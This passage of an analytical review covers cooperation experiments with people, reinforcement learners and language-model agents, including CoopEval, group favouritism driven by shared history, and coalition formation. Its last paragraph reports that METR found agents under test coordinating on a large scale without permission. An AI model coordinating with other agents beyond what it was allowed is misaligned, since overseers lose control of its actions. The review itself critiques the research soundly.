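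Yet many people gave to the world account. Contributions were higher in more globalized countries and among people with more international connections. Probably few people care about strangers that much, so it seems more likely that they gave because of what they expected others to give, or what they felt they ought to give, than because of the payoffs alone.

Groups can also gain at one another's expense. Bornstein's intergroup dilemmas have two groups, and contributing costs the individual, helps the contributor's group and harms the other. In such a game, nobody can tell whether a contributor wanted to help or to harm. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv separated the two motives in 2008 by adding a second pool. Each group had three members, and a token had these effects:

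| Use of one token | Contributor | Each teammate | Each outsider | All six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Help the group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Help the group and harm the other | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

People contributed almost only to the harmless pool. When group members could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. Much of the apparent hostility in the simpler game may therefore arise because players have no other way to help their group.

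Agents that learn from a team reward would have no such preference. Both pools raise the group's average by the same amount, so whether the agents harmed outsiders would depend on chance. Any positive weight on the population's reward would make them prefer the harmless pool. But if harming outsiders also gave the team a small advantage, a very small weight would no longer be enough.

People may also help outsiders less because they choose partners similar to themselves. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020), in *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, found that a preference for similar people promoted cooperation and guided the choice of new links, but also separated groups. Such a network can have a high average rate of cooperation even when little of it occurs between groups.

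### From people to artificial learners

The effects of the rules for links seem the most likely to carry over from people to learning agents, because they depend on opportunities as much as on motives. Any agent can use a right to refuse partners, or to treat each one differently, if its algorithm can learn when doing so benefits it. Reputation can also influence both people and learning agents, though the agents in Cleanup needed a built-in concern for it.

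Artificial learners do not start cooperating as quickly as the people in these experiments did. The players in McKee and colleagues' study cooperated nearly 70% of the time in the first round, before the game could have taught them anything, and played only 15 rounds. The artificial learners that chose their own partners needed thousands of episodes before they usually cooperated. People were applying expectations from outside the game, and a few rounds gave them little time to discover that they could gain by exploiting others. People can still respond quickly when they know the end is near, as the late collapse of cooperation in Wang and colleagues' games shows.

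One could test this difference by replacing the 16 people with independent learners and keeping the simple recommendation rule. If the learners still defected after long training, the rule's success with people would depend on motives beyond the payoffs. Retraining the planner alongside those learners would then show whether link recommendations alone can make cooperation more rewarding than defection, or whether the planner must also move rewards between agents.

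## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its prompt, which is the text it reads before it answers. Most experiments leave the parameters fixed and add the results of each round to the prompt, which may change the model's later choices. The model retains none of these results after the conversation ends. Only a few studies train language models further on rewards, as Ben-Gal and Tong did when they compared shared reward with individual credit.

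A payoff in a prompt is also different from a reward in training. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), language models play a network game in which a player earns 7 for each cooperating neighbour if it cooperates too, and 10 if it defects. The prompt lists these payoffs in a table and states that the neighbours are human. A reinforcement learning agent would drift towards defection in this game, but the payoffs don't update a model with fixed parameters. Such a model defects only if its training and the prompt lead it to, so a change of wording can change the result even when the payoffs stay the same. An experiment that describes a team payoff in a prompt therefore tests how a model responds to the description, and gives little evidence about what would happen if the model learned from a team reward.

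### Which rules produce cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The players were GPT-4o, from May 2024, and several models from 2025, namely Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns a bonus.

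With no further rules, the 2025 models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it mostly free-rode. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see what the new partner did before.
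- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

The next table gives average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After better-paid models spread |
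|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts come closest to reward sharing, because they move reward between players without creating any. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. The defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating earns one point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The models had to write the contracts, vote on the proposals, and then accept or reject the winner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every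 case, and in the public goods game 94% did.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, though some mechanisms require players to see enough of the past and expect enough future rounds. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each one, so the large differences in the table reflect how easily the models found the better equilibrium. A good contract secures cooperation before play begins, while a reputation system works only if each player expects strangers to reward good behaviour. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In theory, the longer record should help because it lets players tell a punisher from an exploiter. Payoffs were lower with the longer record, but the uncertainty in both averages is large enough that the difference may be due to chance.

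The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under universal cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Some of the payments evidently went to the models that played the game better.

The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to whatever worked best. The models themselves did not learn. The high values mean that cooperative play earned more than defection once the models that handled a mechanism badly had become rare. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the result of any single match-up is weak evidence, but the averages draw on more than 50,000 decisions.

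### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups by asking a model for each strategy only once. The model described the strategy in words and then turned it into code, which played the game without further help. The code could react to what others did, but nobody revised it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models from 2025 and 2026, wrote 9,216 strategies in all. They wrote half under instructions to be "selfish" or a synonym, and half under instructions to serve the group.

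The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in groups of 4 to 256 players. The first was a public goods game that doubled contributions. In the second, a threshold game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group contributed 1 each. In the third, a commons game, players harvested a stock that regrew unless they took too much. The only input to each strategy was the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so it could not reward or punish specific players.

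Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who compared payoffs in pairs and tended to copy the model and instruction of a user who was doing better. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each. In the next table, 0% welfare is the lowest possible total reward and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
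|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score in the threshold game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed (calculated from the game's payoffs), so it does not indicate partial success. A group with no contributors scores above the minimum because the worst outcome is to miss the threshold by one contributor.

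Larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. This partly explains the collapse and would affect any kind of agent. In addition, some small groups consist entirely of group-minded strategies by chance, and their high payoffs encourage other users to copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

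The same instruction also produced different behaviour across models. In the public goods game, groups of only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, while selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini earned close to the minimum. But in the commons game with 64 players, even Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare. A user who asks for a considerate agent may therefore get quite different behaviour depending on the model, and a model that does well in one dilemma can do poorly in another.

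### Estimating the weight on others' payoffs

In the simulations with sharing weights, the experimenters set how much each agent's objective depended on others. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to work backwards from a language model's moves to such a weight. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and assumed that each agent acts as if it maximizes

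own payoff + θ × (others' estimated payoffs) − (γ/2) × (sum of squared differences between its action and the others' actions).

An agent with θ = 0 is selfish, and one with θ = 1 values others' payoffs as much as its own, which corresponds to full common interest. The last term, weighted by γ, represents a preference for everyone acting alike.

In their main example, two agents each choose a quantity x and earn x × (15 − total quantity). In the Nash equilibrium both choose 5 and earn 25, but if both choose 3.75 they earn about 28 each. If γ is zero, agent 1's choice is best for its objective when

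θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂.

Both agents started at a quantity of 5, which implies a weight of θ = 0. In the second round, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1's θ was (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By the fifth round both had reached 3.75, which implies θ = 1. The weight fell again near the end, to 0.6 for an agent that chose 4.5 in round 9 and to 0 in the final round.

Yao and colleagues interpret this as altruism that fades as the game nears its end. The simpler explanation is that the agent was selfish throughout and held back only while its partner could still retaliate. An agent that valued its partner's payoff as much as its own would have had no reason to change its quantity in the last round. The estimated θ therefore describes how cooperative the moves were, not whether they came from concern for others or long-term self-interest.

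A single move also cannot determine both weights, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. After a partner raised its quantity, for example, Yao and colleagues set θ to zero and attributed the agent's response entirely to γ, but other combinations of θ and γ would fit that move equally well.

The instructions also affected the outcome. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximize only the current round's payoff, play moved to the Nash equilibrium. In a second game, where agents bid for a resource, they told agents how lower bids would benefit everyone and recommended matching low bids and punishing high ones. Cooperation after such advice is weak evidence of what the model would do without it, and the results come from a handful of runs. Agents that saw only the total of everyone's actions behaved erratically and did not cooperate, even though the total was all they needed to calculate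 their own payoffs.

The same payoff formula describes two firms that sell at a price equal to 15 minus their total output, and in that market the agents' restraint would amount to a cartel.

### Team labels and shared history

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents favour their own group when its members share a name but no reward. The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, from GPT-4o (released in 2024) to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (both released in September 2026). In a typical experiment, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. They spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and an outsider, then made separate test decisions of the same kind.

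Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own side minus the points it gave to the outsider, out of ten. The label effect is the favouritism that the group names produce among agents with no shared past. The history effect is what a record of the ten rounds adds. In one version of the task agents had to give all ten points away, and in the other they could keep some:

| Model | Label effect, must give all | Label effect, may keep some | History effect, must give all | History effect, may keep some |
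|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Labels had a large effect on most models only when giving was free. This matters for earlier studies of group bias in language models because, according to Chen, all the published ones used free allocations. When giving had a cost, most of the favouritism came from past play, and it extended to newcomers who carried the label but had never played.

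When agents read a scripted history in which their group had treated both sides equally, they showed almost no favouritism. When the history showed their group favouring the other side, agents on all 15 OpenAI models favoured that side too. The favouritism seems to come from agents copying what they have seen their group do. The label may still matter indirectly, since it can prompt the first favours that others then copy.

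GPT-6 Astra's score of zero needs careful interpretation for the same reason. The model split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its groups never built up a history of favouritism. When Chen gave it a scripted history in which the groups favoured themselves, it responded strongly. An even-handed model could therefore start to show favouritism after joining a group of less even-handed agents.

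When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider despite the group label, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. Agents did not move to a richer group on their own initiative, even when moving was free, though many agents running on weaker models accepted an invitation.

Chen ran about 4,400 of these small societies, but each entry in the table is based on eight or fewer. Replacing the prompt's original wording with plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 to −0.1, but on the nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points under every wording.

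### Forming coalitions

Chen's agents started in groups assigned by the experimenter, but Guo and colleagues let six agents form their own groups. They treated the result as a hedonic game, in which agents care only about who is in their coalition. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measurements describe an older generation of models.

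Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a coalition S was

v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in S) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

where |S| is the number of members and the last term is the cost of coordinating them. Members shared the value equally. In each round, agents compared their present coalition with others and said whether they would rather move. One agent moved per round, until nobody wanted to or 30 rounds had passed. Guo and colleagues called the outcome Nash stable if every agent then said that it preferred to stay where it was.

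They ran 400 episodes with each method of asking:

| How agents chose | Stable outcomes | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| "Coalition-of-Thought" | 73.2% | 86% |

Coalition-of-Thought is a prompt that has the agent consider the members' skills, how well those skills complement one another, expected performance, coordination costs and its own share. With this prompt, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

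One of Guo and colleagues' two theoretical guarantees is that a stable partition exists and that agents will reach it by moving one at a time, under several assumptions. Any two unequal coalition values must differ by at least some minimum amount, a move that benefits the mover must also raise the total value of all coalitions, and a more capable member must never be worth less than a less capable one. Agents must also notice differences in value of half that minimum, which was 0.04 in this game. The models fell far short of this last condition, choosing unreliably when the difference was smaller than about 0.14 to 0.22.

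The other guarantee relies on consistency. If agents answer difficult comparisons the same way 86% of the time and easy ones 98% of the time, then with five difficult and ten easy comparisons the chance of a stable outcome is at least

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 35%.

The bound assumes that the answers are independent. Guo and colleagues took the factor of 0.90 from the experiment itself, where it is the share of consistent episodes that ended in a stable outcome. With the 0.38 that their theory guarantees, the bound drops to about 14%. The observed 73.2% is compatible with either bound but does little to confirm the theory.

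A more serious problem is that most outcomes were unstable under the value formula. By that formula, an agent alone earns between 0.51 and 0.57, a member of the best possible pair earns 0.19, and members of larger coalitions earn less. These figures are not in the paper but follow from the agents' published scores. The only Nash-stable arrangement is therefore for all six agents to work alone. Yet Guo and colleagues report an average of 2.8 coalitions per episode. At most 36% of episodes could have ended with everyone alone, and only if all the rest ended with a single coalition of six.

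The models probably stayed together because the prompt had them estimate a coalition's benefits and costs themselves, and their estimates favored teamwork more than the formula did. The 73.2% therefore measures how often all six agents said they were content. It shows that structured questions make stated preferences more consistent, but it isn't evidence that the agents found coalitions in which none of them could earn more by leaving.

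Staying together may have been sensible for the task, which was answering questions. The agents got 81% right with Coalition-of-Thought, compared with 72% under direct questioning. If coalitions did improve the answers, the formula may penalize coordination too heavily.

### From games to teamwork

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour in games predicts how well it works in a team. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games in two groups of five copies. Copies of the same model then formed four teams of two or three agents, which took turns analysing a data set and wrote a scientific report from a shared budget. There were 17,388 of these runs. Another language model scored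 the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The next table shows how the scores changed when a measure from the games was one standard deviation higher, after statistical controls for size and general ability:

| Measure from the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributions to the group's pool in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
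| Withdrawals from a shared pool to fund joint production | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Extraction from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| The same, when members can punish one another | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

These results are less encouraging than the paper's title suggests, since they show no general trait of cooperativeness that helps on every score. Models that put more effort into coordination wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but lower in quality and less complete. Models that contributed more to their group's pool did worse on two of the three scores.

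Kumar and colleagues put most weight on withdrawals, the only measure in the table that points in the same direction for all three scores. They read high withdrawals as greed or disengagement, but agents in that game withdraw resources to produce, and a group's production is proportional to the product of its members' withdrawals. If all ten agents withdraw the same whole number of units, the best amount is 6 out of 10 each, because with 5 the project fails and with 7 they waste resources (calculated from the game's rules). An agent that withdraws nothing makes the project fail for everyone. A high average withdrawal can therefore reflect greed in one model and a proper contribution in another.

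The figures for the common resource look unreliable too. Two nearly identical games have large effects on quality in opposite directions, which often happens when a regression includes two measures that rise and fall together. The 3,473 observations also come from only 41 models, and the equation has no separate error term for each model, so the reported ranges of uncertainty are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causes.

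Team size also mattered a little. Teams of three agents scored about 0.01 higher than teams of two on both accuracy and quality, but 0.05 lower on completeness. The agents all worked on the same report with fixed parameters, so neither free-riding on a team reward nor the difficulty of learning from a team reward can explain the drop. The extra member may have used up more of the budget.

Agents can also coordinate without being asked to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had coordinated on a large scale without permission. It is unclear whether a shared reward played any part. Coordination alone does not show that it did, because agents with separate rewards can also gain by acting together.
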